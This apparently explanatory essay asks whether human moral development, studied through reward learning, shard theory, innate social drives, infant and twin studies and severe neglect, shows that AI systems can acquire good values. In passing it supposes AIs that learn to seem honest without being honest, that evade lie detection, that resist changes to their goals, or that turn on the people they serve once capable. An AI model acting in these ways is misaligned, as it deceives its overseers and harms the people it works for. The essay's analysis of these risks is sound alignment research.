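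But the critic doesn't need that assumption. If learners come to want whatever they had in mind just before a reward, an AI that watches the share price all day may well come to want a high number on the screen. On this account, the baby came to care about a person because one happened to be there when she was rewarded.

### What genes cannot refer to

The formula takes the reward as given, and in humans the reward has to come from circuits that genes build. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that these circuits must be fairly crude. Suppose developers want an AI to value trees. They might want to reward it whenever it thinks about trees, but they can't write a program before training that finds its concept of a tree, because they don't know where or in what form the concept will appear.

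Genes face the same obstacle. A child learns what death is, and Turner thinks the concept forms in the cortex, a part of the brain that starts out more or less random. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and adds fear, or one that detects thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or a rival's higher status. They can build circuits that respond to sensory input, because the nerve fibres from the eye arrive in a predictable place. Such a circuit could detect a cute face and trigger a reward.

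Turner argues that people blind from birth have a very different brain layout, yet still care about people. Turner offers this as an answer to the suggestion that every brain puts its concept of a person in roughly the same place, where a circuit could find it. A circuit tied to the usual place would miss the concept in people blind from birth.

He at first put the chance that genes can detect when someone is thinking about other people at less than 4 per cent. By 2024, after engineers found a way to direct what a network learns into a chosen region of it, he put the chance that genes can reach several such thoughts at 30 per cent. "Inaccessible" is therefore too strong for his current view.

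The argument would help developers if it held. People do care about their families, so genes either overcame the obstacle or produced caring without overcoming it. Developers might be able to copy the method in the first case, and in the second they wouldn't need to find the AI's concepts at all. But the argument wouldn't help them if genes used a method that works only in brains.

A reader of *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of Turner and Pope, guessed that describing the brain's innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions.

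### Faces, hens and siblings

Simple cues can direct a baby's attention towards people. Babies less than an hour old turn further to follow a drawing of a face than a drawing with the same features scrambled. The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a crude innate detector keeps newborns looking at faces while a separate system learns to tell people apart. The detector only has to respond to a rough arrangement of dark patches, so it can work without a concept of a person.

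A newly hatched chick follows the first conspicuous moving thing it sees and soon becomes attached to it. On a farm this is nearly always its mother, but experimenters have imprinted chicks on coloured boxes, and goslings followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. The chick's genes give it the tendency to follow and a period for learning what to follow, but the particular animal it becomes attached to depends on its surroundings.

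Human feelings about siblings may work in a similar way. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides published a study of about 600 people that tested two cues people may use to tell who is a blood relative. The first was seeing one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn, which only an older child can do. The second was the number of years the two had lived together as children. The study compared these cues with how many favours people did for the sibling, whether they would donate a kidney, and how disgusting they found the thought of sex with the sibling.

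People who had seen their mother with their newborn sibling were generous towards that sibling and strongly averse to incest with them, however long the two had lived together. Among the others, generosity and aversion both grew with the number of years they had shared a home. These cues seemed to matter more than beliefs about who was related, since long co-residence had much the same effect on feelings about step-siblings and adopted siblings. The cues also predicted how wrong people thought incest was in families they didn't know, so childhood living arrangements had apparently shaped a general moral opinion.

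These are correlations from questionnaires, and they have other possible explanations. For instance, parents often ask older children to look after the baby, which could make those children protective without any special mechanism. If the interpretation is right, it is mixed evidence for Turner's view. The feelings about step-siblings fit his claim that genes rely on cues and have no access to the concept of a sibling. But "my mother caring for a newborn" is a far more complicated cue than a pattern of dark patches, because a child has to have learned who its mother is.

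*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes how a cue could become attached to a learned concept. When a spider skitters past, part of the brainstem responds to the movement by making the person jumpy and drawing their attention to the spider. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts are active at that moment and triggers the same reaction when those thoughts return. Later, the person feels jumpy when a friend mentions a spider behind the sofa. Without the shift of attention, someone who was daydreaming about a pop star when the spider appeared would learn to fear pop stars.

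This process avoids much of Turner's obstacle. Genes don't have to locate the concept of a spider, because learning links the reaction to whatever concept is active when the cue appears.

### Values as many small influences

Turner and Pope's account of what happens next is called shard theory. According to *The heritability of human values*, they developed it in a series of essays in summer and autumn 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions. Past rewards have strengthened it, and it becomes active in situations like those in which the rewards came.

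A toddler who finds biscuits in a kitchen cupboard acquires an influence that draws him to the cupboard whenever he is in the kitchen. He acquires another when he comforts his crying sister and she hugs him. As he grows, he learns to imagine the results of his actions, and each active influence makes an imagined plan more or less attractive. At seven he may save his last biscuit for his sister because thinking of her makes that plan more appealing than eating it. On this view, his values are the whole collection of such influences. A man can be gentle at home and ruthless at work because he learned different things in the two places, and neither set of values is more truly his than the other.

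According to the theory, the daughter can still love her father after he stops feeding her because a value can help to preserve itself once the original reward has gone. Once she can plan, her love for him affects which experiences she has. She visits him, which brings new rewards, and she avoids things she expects would make her stop caring, such as heroin.

Shard theory explains why people's values vary so much and depend so heavily on the situation. But it can explain almost any behaviour by supposing a suitable history of rewards, which makes it hard to test. It also has to explain why children with very different upbringings so often come to care about family and friends. Turner and Pope answer that people share the same basic rewards and learning process, so the theory depends on what those rewards are.

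Studies of twins attribute a good part of the differences in adults' personalities and attitudes to genes, which seems odd if values come from experience. In his comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that people try out different ways of behaving and repeat those they enjoy, and that genes affect what they enjoy. Two sisters may both go to parties at 16, but if one loves them and the other dreads them, they may have different friends and different ideas of a good life by 30. Twin studies are therefore compatible with learned values, as long as the innate rewards are strong and varied enough to steer the learning.

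### Innate social drives

In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), Byrnes argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from innate rewards that arise mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two old regions deep in the brain. He defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward, and he thinks the desire soon fades if the concept stops predicting reward. On this view, a daughter keeps loving her father because something about him is still rewarding.

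*Social drives 1* (2025) divides the main social rewards into four, depending on how a person sees someone else and whom that other person is thinking about:

| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| I see them as a friend | **Sympathy:** I want them to be happy | **Approval:** I want them to think well of me |
| I see them as an enemy | **Schadenfreude:** I enjoy their suffering | **Provocation:** I want to pick a fight |

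Byrnes proposes that a single circuit produces all four. When someone notices another person, the brain briefly ignores its own body's signals, so any feeling that comes to mind then describes the other person. If a man looks at his colleague Zoe and the idea of stress comes to mind, the circuit treats the stress as hers. It then produces a pleasant or unpleasant signal, which is stronger if she matters to him. Eye contact triggers the circuit especially well, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The same circuit could therefore make him want Zoe to be happy and also want her to like him.

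A simpler theory is that sympathy needs no special circuit. Beren Millidge argues that a brain which has learned to predict its own pain will react similarly to someone else's, because the two situations are alike. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to treat similar things differently, as people do with tofu and feta. The formula for prediction errors supports Byrnes. Suppose a boy has cut his own knee and now predicts a reward of −1 when he sees his brother's cut knee. Nothing hurts, so δ is 0 − (−1), or +1, and the prediction shrinks to −0.5, then −0.25. His sympathy would soon disappear unless seeing his brother in pain produced a real unpleasant signal.

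Sympathy of this kind also gives people a reason to look away. Someone who feels bad at the sight of suffering can relieve the feeling by helping, but also by thinking about something else, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or is really fine. Byrnes finds it less puzzling that people look away than that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the explanation is approval, since people like to see themselves as compassionate.

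The reward people get from approval does more than make them seek compliments. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that people get a little of this reward just by imagining how they look to those they admire, and that they may do this thousands of times a day. He calls the result pride. Someone whose friends admire readers will think of her love of books as part of who she is and her restlessness as a failing. If her friends were hikers, she might instead identify with her restlessness and see her love of books as the failing. Pride can also keep people honest when nobody will find out, because the imagined disapproval still stings a little.

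One reader objected that a wish for approval explains why people follow rules but not why they began to punish those who break them. If nobody had ever punished liars, punishing one would not have shown that the punisher valued honesty. Byrnes suggested that anger came first, for ordinary reasons. For example, two sisters may get angry with each other if one wants pizza, the other wants sushi and their parents will buy only one. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they think are bad. After that, anger at a liar can win the approval of people who value honesty.

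Other scholars give culture a larger role. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues, as Byrnes does, that approval and disapproval act as reward and punishment, and that they have spread norms since early in human history. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes challenges the view that people inherit specialised mental equipment for handling rules, and proposes that this equipment comes from cultural evolution. Byrnes's theory could be compatible with this proposal, because a general wish for approval is enough to make a child learn whatever rules its neighbours have.

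### How much of this has neuroscience found?

Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the learning process that attaches reactions to concepts "rock-solid", but calls the social circuit more speculative and, at best, oversimplified. The circuit depends on two groups of neurons that nobody has found, one responding to friends and the other to enemies. He expects them to exist partly because the hypothalamus has a similar pair for hunger and fullness.

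Experiments on rats fit the theory loosely. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and they will free a trapped rat if they are friendly with it. But Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism might explain this, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a contented rat.

Psychopathy may be better evidence, because some people seem to largely lack the social rewards. Byrnes thinks these people have unusually weak bodily arousal, which in his theory would weaken both sympathy and approval but not hunger. This matches the usual picture of psychopaths as having ordinary appetites and little guilt, but Byrnes knew that picture when he designed the theory, so the match is not a successful prediction.

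It is hard to get new predictions from Byrnes's theory. A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed several experiments, including one on whether speakers feel more stage fright when more of the audience is looking at them. Byrnes replied that he could explain a positive or a negative correlation equally well, since nervous speakers might avoid looking at the audience. He is probably right, in which case neither result would support his theory.

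There is more agreement on the general idea that the brain has many specific rewards. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network structure and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals should train the networks. Its author suggested in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many such signals, three years before Byrnes began working on social instincts. Neuroscience therefore supports fairly well the claims that the brain learns from prediction errors and has innate drives, but it does not yet show which drives make people care about each other.

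### Building such values into an AI

If shard theory is right, developers may not need a perfect reward. Human rewards are crude, and people still come to love particular children and dogs. What the AI is thinking about when a reward arrives, and the order of its experiences, would matter more. A developer would want the AI to understand human welfare early, and would then reward it for helping someone while it is thinking about that person. Caring about people could be one of its many values, as it is for most humans. But a reward strengthens whatever was active at the time, which might be concern for the user or only a sense of what the user likes to hear.

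If Byrnes is right, somebody has to design the reward with great care. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives an example of how hard that is. Developers can punish only the lies they detect, so a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Children face this penalty from their parents too. Byrnes thinks many people become honest anyway because they take pride in being honest, so he wants to know whether an AI could have something like pride.

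In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers how to build versions of sympathy and approval for an AI that learns as the brain does:

- Developers would need to find the AI's concepts of human feelings and label them, perhaps by letting it watch a great many videos of people and then inspecting its network.
- They would have to make sure that it uses those concepts when it deals with people, for example with detectors for faces and voices.
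- They would then reward it when people seem happy or pleased with it. They could choose whose approval counts, which parents of teenagers cannot do.

Byrnes would leave out the two rewards that involve enemies if he could. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, since an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Wanting approval as well should restrain the AI, because people would be horrified. But an AI that wanted approval might learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. It might also sympathize with the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people.

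Byrnes hopes that pride in honesty could grow from a source other than approval. Some people innately hate being confused and love working things out. They come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and want to be like them. An AI with the same dislike of confusion might develop in the same way. Byrnes admits that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose anything so roundabout, and he is undecided whether this makes it a fragile plan or a valuable discovery. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (2025), he said he had "strong concerns" that approval would not work in an AI, but no proof that it couldn't.

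The choice between the two accounts also depends on whether an AI keeps learning. Byrnes expects a desire to fade when it stops predicting reward, because human brains keep learning from rewards throughout life. He treats imprinting as an exception because that learning happens early and then stops. Most current language models resemble the imprinted chick because their parameters do not change while people use them. If training gave such a model some concern for its users, ordinary use would not weaken it, even if helping them no longer brought reward. An AI that kept learning from rewards would need a lasting source of them to keep that concern, as the daughter does once her father has stopped bringing milk.

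## How reliably does human moral development produce good values?

Parents have raised billions of children, so we have a long record of how people's values turn out, even if nobody fully understands why. Most people come to care about somebody, far fewer care much about strangers, and a small minority hardly seem to care about anyone. An AI has neither a human brain nor a human childhood, so for AI, why people develop good values matters as much as how often they do.

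### Do babies prefer helpers?

If concern for others is partly innate, signs of it might appear before parents have had much time to teach it. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden shape with eyes, which kept failing to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the babies both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Hamlin and colleagues took this as support for the view that judging others by how they treat third parties is a biological adaptation.

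Other researchers have struggled to repeat the result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), only 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, even though Hamlin had given the researchers detailed advice. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger attempt, known as ManyBabies 4, by 37 laboratories on five continents. The laboratories tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and could use the results of 567. About 49 per cent of those who saw the hill scene chose the helper, which is no better than chance.

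Babies may still have the preference. All 37 laboratories used the same method, and *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) says it is hard to know whether the babies had no preference, the method failed to reveal one, or something else, such as the pandemic, interfered.

Some studies that measure where babies look, instead of what they reach for, have found a preference for helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 babies a puppet that returned a bear's lost ball and another that ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the babies looked longer at the helper. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.98 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. But when one puppet acted out of character on the last of five occasions, only one of several analyses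 found a preference for the kinder puppet, and none did when the out-of-character act came first.

In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested five-day-old babies, who can have learned very little about helping. The babies saw two animations in which a ball seemed to be trying to climb a slope. In one, another ball pushed it up, and in the other, it was pushed down. Of 18 newborns, 14 looked longer at the helping, with averages of 46 seconds for helping and 30 for hindering (*d* = 1.53). In a repeat with 18 more newborns, 14 again looked longer at the helping (*d* = 1.31). The first experiment also included a check in which the pushed ball never moved by itself, and the preference disappeared. The repeat did not include that check.

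These effects are surprisingly large for such young babies, and the samples are small. Babies may also look longer at something because it interests them rather than because they like it. Even a firm preference for helpers would be weak evidence about a baby's own values, since selfish people also benefit from helpful neighbours.

Toddlers' behaviour is more informative. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 22 of 24 children aged 18 months helped an adult they barely knew at least once, for example by handing back something he had dropped. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* (2026) summarises evidence that toddlers in many cultures help and comfort others, and that three-year-olds protest when someone behaves badly. But a child gives up almost nothing by picking up a dropped peg. *Preschoolers' prosocial behavior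 in groups* (2025) also warns against treating such behaviour as one trait, because helping and sharing probably have different motives. A child who readily fetches things for others may therefore still refuse to share food.

### What do societies agree on?

Moral development would seem more reliable if children everywhere grew up to approve of much the same conduct. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for such agreement in anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperation, and searched 3,460 paragraphs for signs of approval or disapproval. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other paragraphs described them as respecting property.

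| Conduct | Societies with evidence of approval | Examples that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | Not stealing, at least from one's own group |
| Helping family | 47 | Caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death |
| Helping one's group | 44 | Working together, favouring members, going to war in its defence |
| Reciprocating | 43 | Returning a favour, taking revenge |
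| Deferring to superiors | 35 | Obeying elders and chiefs |
| Being brave | 32 | Courage in battle, enduring pain |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | Compromising over a border |

Curry and colleagues found approval in 264 of the table's 420 combinations of society and conduct, and no evidence either way in the other 156. Thin records probably explain some of these gaps. The figure for dividing resources is also low because the coders left out general praise for sharing, which was common. Two of the three coders were also co-authors, and the coders at first agreed only moderately about which paragraphs counted. But they never disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval, so the near-unanimous approval is probably real.

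However, approving of cooperation falls far short of caring about everyone. Several of the examples involve helping one's own side against another, and approval of revenge counts as support for the theory. Respect for property covered whatever people in a society could own, which Curry and colleagues note included other people in some societies. They also could not measure how strongly people held each value or what people did when two values conflicted. Their impression was that family came before the group in some places and after it in others.

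The psychologist Paul Bloom, who co-wrote the original infant study, pointed out in a published comment that the theory omits some of the most basic moral rules. Someone who punches a stranger in the face would be condemned almost anywhere, and Bloom suspects that the rule against this is closer to the core of morality than bravery or property. Curry and colleagues replied that people judge violence by its context, condemning an assault but approving of punishment or self-defence. If they are right, people share a set of rules for getting along with those they deal with, and those rules protect outsiders poorly.

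### How far does concern extend?

People still treat outsiders somewhat worse, though the difference is small when little is at stake. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) gave 18,411 people ten units of mostly hypothetical money for each of 12 decisions. They could keep the units or give some to a partner, who would receive double. On average they gave away about 41 per cent. They gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries. The average effect was a *d* of 0.22, meaning a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger than one to somebody else about 56 per cent of the time. People favoured compatriots as much in private as when they expected others to see their choices.

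Distance also softens moral judgement. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked 237 adults, from Amazonian villagers to Californians, about acts such as rape, theft and wife-beating. Nearly all called the acts bad. In all seven societies, participants judged the same acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away. In four, they were also less severe if a local authority said the act was "not bad". The questions always came in the same order, and asking people to judge an act again after changing one detail may suggest to them that their answer should change. Other researchers disputed the interpretation, and Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) defended it in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*. Most participants still condemned a distant rape, but less strongly.

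For thousands of years, people who loved their children and kept their word to their neighbours also bought and sold slaves. Most of them presumably had an ordinary capacity for sympathy and guilt, but they did not extend it to the people they owned. Human development therefore produces concern for some people much more reliably than concern for everyone. A developer who wants an AI to care about everyone it affects wants something that an ordinary upbringing has often failed to produce.

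### How many people lack concern?

Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes lack of remorse, shallow feelings, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of 11,497 adults in the general population and estimated its prevalence at 4.5 per cent. The estimate was 1.2 per cent in studies that used the standard clinical checklist, which trained assessors complete. Jeremy Coid and colleagues had earlier surveyed 638 adults in British households and estimated 0.6 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 1.6 per cent.

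On the stricter measures, about 99 adults in 100 are not psychopaths. However, psychopathy is a matter of degree, and the cut-off is partly a convention. The checklist also counts impulsive and criminal behaviour, so it is an imperfect measure of whether someone cares about others. A low score also doesn't show that a person has good values, as the slave owners illustrate. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how often human development fails in one way.

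### What twin studies show

To separate inheritance from upbringing, psychologists compare identical twins with fraternal twins. Both kinds usually grow up together, but identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If genes matter for a trait, identical twins should therefore be more alike. In the simplest calculation,

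heritability = 2 × (*r*<sub>identical</sub> − *r*<sub>fraternal</sub>).

Here *r* is the correlation between twins' scores, which is 1 if each pair's scores match perfectly and 0 if the scores are unrelated. The difference is doubled because fraternal twins already share half of the relevant genes.

In 2006 Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin reported on more than 9,000 pairs of British twins whose parents had rated how kind and helpful they were. They divided the differences between children as follows:

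| Source of differences | Age 2 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 32% | 61% |
| Environment the twins share | 47% | 3% |
| Everything else, including measurement error | 21% | 36% |

The figures for age seven correspond to correlations of about 0.64 for identical twins and 0.335 for fraternal twins, since 2 × (0.64 − 0.335) is 0.61. Some of the apparent effect of the home at age two may come from bias in the parents' ratings, because a mother who rates everyone generously will rate both twins highly. But teachers' ratings at age seven also showed that genes had a strong influence and the shared home a weak one.

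Genes seem to matter at least as much for the lack of concern. Children with callous-unemotional traits show little guilt or empathy, and psychologists regard these traits as a possible early sign of psychopathy. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins. Genes accounted for about 67 per cent of the gap between the most callous children and the average child, and the shared home accounted for none of it.

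A heritability of 61 per cent means that genetic differences account for 61 per cent of the variation in kindness among children in a particular population, not that genes supply 61 per cent of each child's kindness. Genes are the reason people have five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is low because many people with fewer fingers lost them in accidents. Similarly, if all children inherited exactly the same pleasure in company, that pleasure would add nothing to the heritability of kindness, even if no child could become kind without it.

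The small effect of the shared home needs the same caution. Nearly all the twins had homes with enough food and at least one adult who looked after them. Diet explains little of the difference in children's heights where every child has enough to eat, but it would explain a great deal in a famine. Genes can also work through upbringing. If a baby's genes make it smile a lot, it may get more cuddles, and a twin study would count the effect of those cuddles as genetic.

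Twin studies cannot show whether concern for others requires particular innate drives, because every twin has a human brain. They also cannot show how much harm a very bad upbringing would do, because few twins have spent their early years in an institution.

### What severe neglect shows

After Romania's communist government fell in December 1989, British families adopted children from its overcrowded orphanages, where many had received hardly any individual care. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of these children and compared them with 52 children adopted within Britain who had not suffered such neglect. Most of the Romanian children had entered institutions soon after birth, so how long they stayed depended largely on when families could come for them. This makes it less likely that the children who stayed longest were different from the others from the start.

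In 2017, when the adoptees were in their early twenties, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported that those who had spent less than six months in an institution were doing about as well as the British adoptees on most measures. Those who had stayed longer had more symptoms of autism, inattention and overactivity, and were more likely to be indiscriminately friendly with strangers. These problems had persisted through years of family life, although the early gap in intelligence had closed. Of the 72 long-stay adoptees still in the study, 15 had been free of problems at every assessment.

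Early neglect can evidently do lasting social damage to children who presumably had ordinary genes. But a child who will walk off with any stranger isn't necessarily callous, so the damage is only indirect evidence about concern for others.

Researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned half of 136 children living in institutions, aged six to 31 months, to high-quality foster care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about age 12, children who had lived in institutions showed more callous-unemotional traits than children who never had. Boys assigned to foster care showed fewer of these traits than boys who had received the usual care, and the benefit seemed to come from caregivers who responded when a child was upset. Foster care made no such difference for girls. An effect in only one sex is more likely to be due to chance, but the random assignment makes this better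 evidence of causation than any comparison of existing families.

Ordinary parenting may also matter for children who inherit a risk of callousness. In a 2016 study of 561 adopted children by Luke Hyde and colleagues, those whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. But this inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. Some of this pattern may reflect the child's effect on the mother, since an affectionate toddler is easier to praise.

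The evidence fits a view of moral development in which both genes and care are needed, and good care can partly make up for an unfavourable inheritance. A large role for genes therefore doesn't imply a small role for care.

### Would the same experience work on a different learner?

Some children grow up in ordinary homes, with siblings who turn out kind, and still show little guilt or empathy. This is the best human evidence for pessimism about AI. If fairly small inherited differences between human brains can cause this, an AI, which differs far more from any human brain, might learn what kindness is from the same experience without coming to want to be kind. The agreement between 60 societies is not evidence against this, because people in all of them had much the same innate drives.

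Raising different species in the same way is a more direct test, because it varies the brain and keeps the upbringing fixed. In 2005 József Topál and colleagues found that 16-week-old dog puppies treated their owner quite differently from a stranger, but hand-reared wolves of the same age did not. A later study by Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues, of ten wolves and 12 dogs that people had raised identically, found that the wolves did show attachment to a familiar person. So it is unclear how much the brain matters even between close relatives. Wolves are also highly social animals, so their attachment to people would be weak evidence about a learner with no social drives.

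An optimist can point to the orphanages as evidence that experience matters a good deal. Children with ordinary human brains developed badly without care, and foster care seems to have made some of them less callous. Experience also seems to have widened people's concern. British merchants could legally trade in slaves until 1807, and today hardly anyone in Britain would defend the trade. Selection cannot have changed a whole population's drives so much in about eight generations, so the difference must come mainly from what people learned. Romano and colleagues found that people's general willingness to give to a partner varied more between countries than their favouritism did, and that this willingness was related to local norms and institutions. Concern for strangers may therefore depend heavily on culture, and language models learn from an enormous amount of written culture.

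But care and culture had these effects on people, who have the social drives that the imaginary snake among its classmates lacked. A foster mother who picks up a crying boy gives him something he already wants, and the campaigners against slavery appealed to readers who could already feel pity. The pessimist's argument is stronger on this point, and developers can't assume that an AI trained on similar experience would turn out as well as most children do.

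However, the pessimist's conclusion applies only to an AI with nothing in place of human drives. A suitable reward might do some of what the wish for comfort and company does for a child. Developers can test this with an experiment that psychologists could not run on children. They can give many copies of a learner the same experience, change only the rewards, and compare how the copies treat people when kindness brings no reward.

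## Do human values show that values can be chosen, and would they survive more power?

Nobody decided in advance which values humans should develop. People worked out what human values are by watching how humans behave, so we should expect most humans to live up to them.

### Drawing the standard from the result

This objection came up in an exchange on an online forum. An optimist argued that weak genetic tendencies and a system of innate rewards reliably produce adults who care about their own group, since hardly anyone is nice to their family for 25 years and then turns out to have been pretending. A critic replied that this argument is circular, because the optimist infers the target from the values people end up with and then credits the reward system with hitting it.

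The critic also doubted that the optimist would ever count a human trait as a failure:

| Trait | Example | How an optimist can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Common and good | Empathy | The process works |
| Rare and bad | Psychopathy | The process nearly always works |
| Rare and good | Boundless compassion | Nobody expected that much |
| Common and bad | Selfishness, laziness | These are normal human values |

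Only a trait that was both terrible and common would count against the optimist. A society full of people with such a trait would probably not last, so the absence of one is weak evidence. The rarity of long deceptions is also weak evidence, because hardly anyone could gain enormous power that way. The critic imagined a button that would let people take over the world after pretending to be lovely for 25 years, and thought that some people would certainly press it, but by no means all.

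The critic is right that we can't use adult behaviour both to define the intended values and to prove that people acquired them. But the optimist also appealed to research on brains and machine learning, which could provide evidence that isn't circular. If researchers identified people's innate drives without looking at adults' values, and then correctly predicted those values from the drives, that would be some evidence for the optimist's view.

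Whether human values are the right ones to copy is a separate question. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) considers how alignment is affected by arguments that cast doubt on our values because of their evolutionary origins. If those arguments succeed, an AI that matched human values perfectly could share our mistakes.

### A forecast from 100,000 years ago

The optimist imagined an anthropologist living 100,000 years ago who somehow understood the innate reward system. She would have correctly predicted that people would still love their children, sympathise with their own group and want revenge. Byrnes's demigod Ev was surprised by many things in 2025, but they were mostly details.

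To see how far such a forecast could go, suppose the anthropologist knew that people enjoy the company of babies, and also knew about three of the social drives that Byrnes proposes:

| Innate drive | What she gets right | What she gets wrong or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in babies | Most parents love their children | She expects big families wherever food is plentiful |
| Sympathy for friends | People help relatives and companions | She expects nobody to give money to strangers overseas or campaign for farm animals |
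| Pleasure in the approval of people one admires | People seek status and follow local rules | She can't say which rules, so she doesn't foresee monks who are proud of their celibacy |
| Pleasure in an enemy's suffering | People want revenge | She expects them to take it themselves, but many now leave it to the courts |

She predicts the general kinds of value well, but often fails to predict whom or what people will value. The exercise also makes her look better at predicting than she is, because Byrnes already knew how modern people behave when he proposed these drives.

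The critic also replied that someone who knew nothing about drives could have filled in the middle column by asking which values help people keep their influence in a group whose members need one another. On this view, the forecast succeeds only because influence was hard to keep and people who neglected their allies lost it. An agent that could keep its influence without effort would be free to act on almost any values, so the method would predict nothing about it.

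Cases in which a drive leads to something useless can help separate the two explanations. If people have a circuit that responds to large eyes and round faces, they should be fond of puppies, which do little to increase anyone's influence. Similarly, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides found sibling-like feelings towards step-siblings, which a theory of innate cues predicts but a theory of useful values does not obviously predict. Knowing the drives therefore seems to help predict people's values, and this is the best reply to the charge of circularity.

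But to choose values, a designer has to work in the other direction, from a value to the drives and experiences that would produce it. For example, to get people to care about strangers, an anthropologist would have had to know what to add to sympathy for friends, and the right-hand column suggests that she wouldn't have known.

Parents try to choose their children's values, but *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* points out that forcing a child to behave a certain way doesn't necessarily make the child adopt the values behind that behaviour. Belyaev's foxes are better evidence that values can be chosen, since he decided to breed for tameness before he began. But he was choosing one simple trait, and he could test it by putting a hand in a cage.

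### Values that lasted through language and writing

Krakovna and colleagues considered a plan in which developers find an AI with good goals before its abilities increase sharply, then rely on the AI's own interest in protecting those goals. They mention one sign that this might work: human values seem to have survived the invention of language and writing, which greatly increased what people could do.

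They also doubt how much this shows. Values such as friendship and social status may have lasted because selection kept favouring them, without people having to protect them deliberately. A man who lost interest in his friends after learning to write would have had fewer allies when he needed help.

Selection is a better explanation for language than for writing, which is only about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, old. But human values also had support throughout from the fact that each baby starts life with much the same drives, whatever its parents have become. A change in one person's values therefore usually ends with that person unless others learn it. An AI that rewrote itself or trained its own successor might not be reset in this way.

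The plan also requires that an AI can think about its goals before it becomes a powerful planner. Krakovna and colleagues consider this likely, because many people who are bad at planning can still tell that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. An AI that foresaw a bad change in its goals could refuse it. It might still miss a subtle change, or fail to see that a harmless-looking one would lead to another.

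One reader objected that the plan guards against the wrong danger. An AI could keep its old goals through a sharp left turn and still stop doing what people want, because doing what people want was never the best way to achieve those goals. For example, a trading program whose only goal is to make money will serve its customers well until it becomes capable of robbing them. Krakovna replied that preserving goals includes extending them correctly to new situations, and that a model whose goal really was to help people would ask them how. The reader concluded that most of the work of alignment would then have to be done before the sharp left turn.

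Human history is fairly good evidence that drives can outlast a great increase in ability, but it is much weaker evidence about whether someone who designed those drives would be happy with the results. For example, people still liked sweetness after they learned to make ice cream, and that liking now leads many of them to eat more sugar than is healthy.

### How little power one person has

All this evidence comes from agents with very little power compared with the AIs that pessimists worry about. A person can't make copies of herself or redesign her brain. Even an emperor depends on cooks, generals and tax collectors, and eventually has to leave the empire to a successor. Marcus Aurelius, whom historians generally consider a thoughtful and able ruler, left Rome to his son Commodus, who was neither thoughtful nor able.

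People also pursue many loose goals at once. Krakovna and colleagues, too, see this as a reason to doubt that a very capable AI must pursue a single goal, but it could also mean that human values have never been tested by someone pursuing one of them to the extreme.

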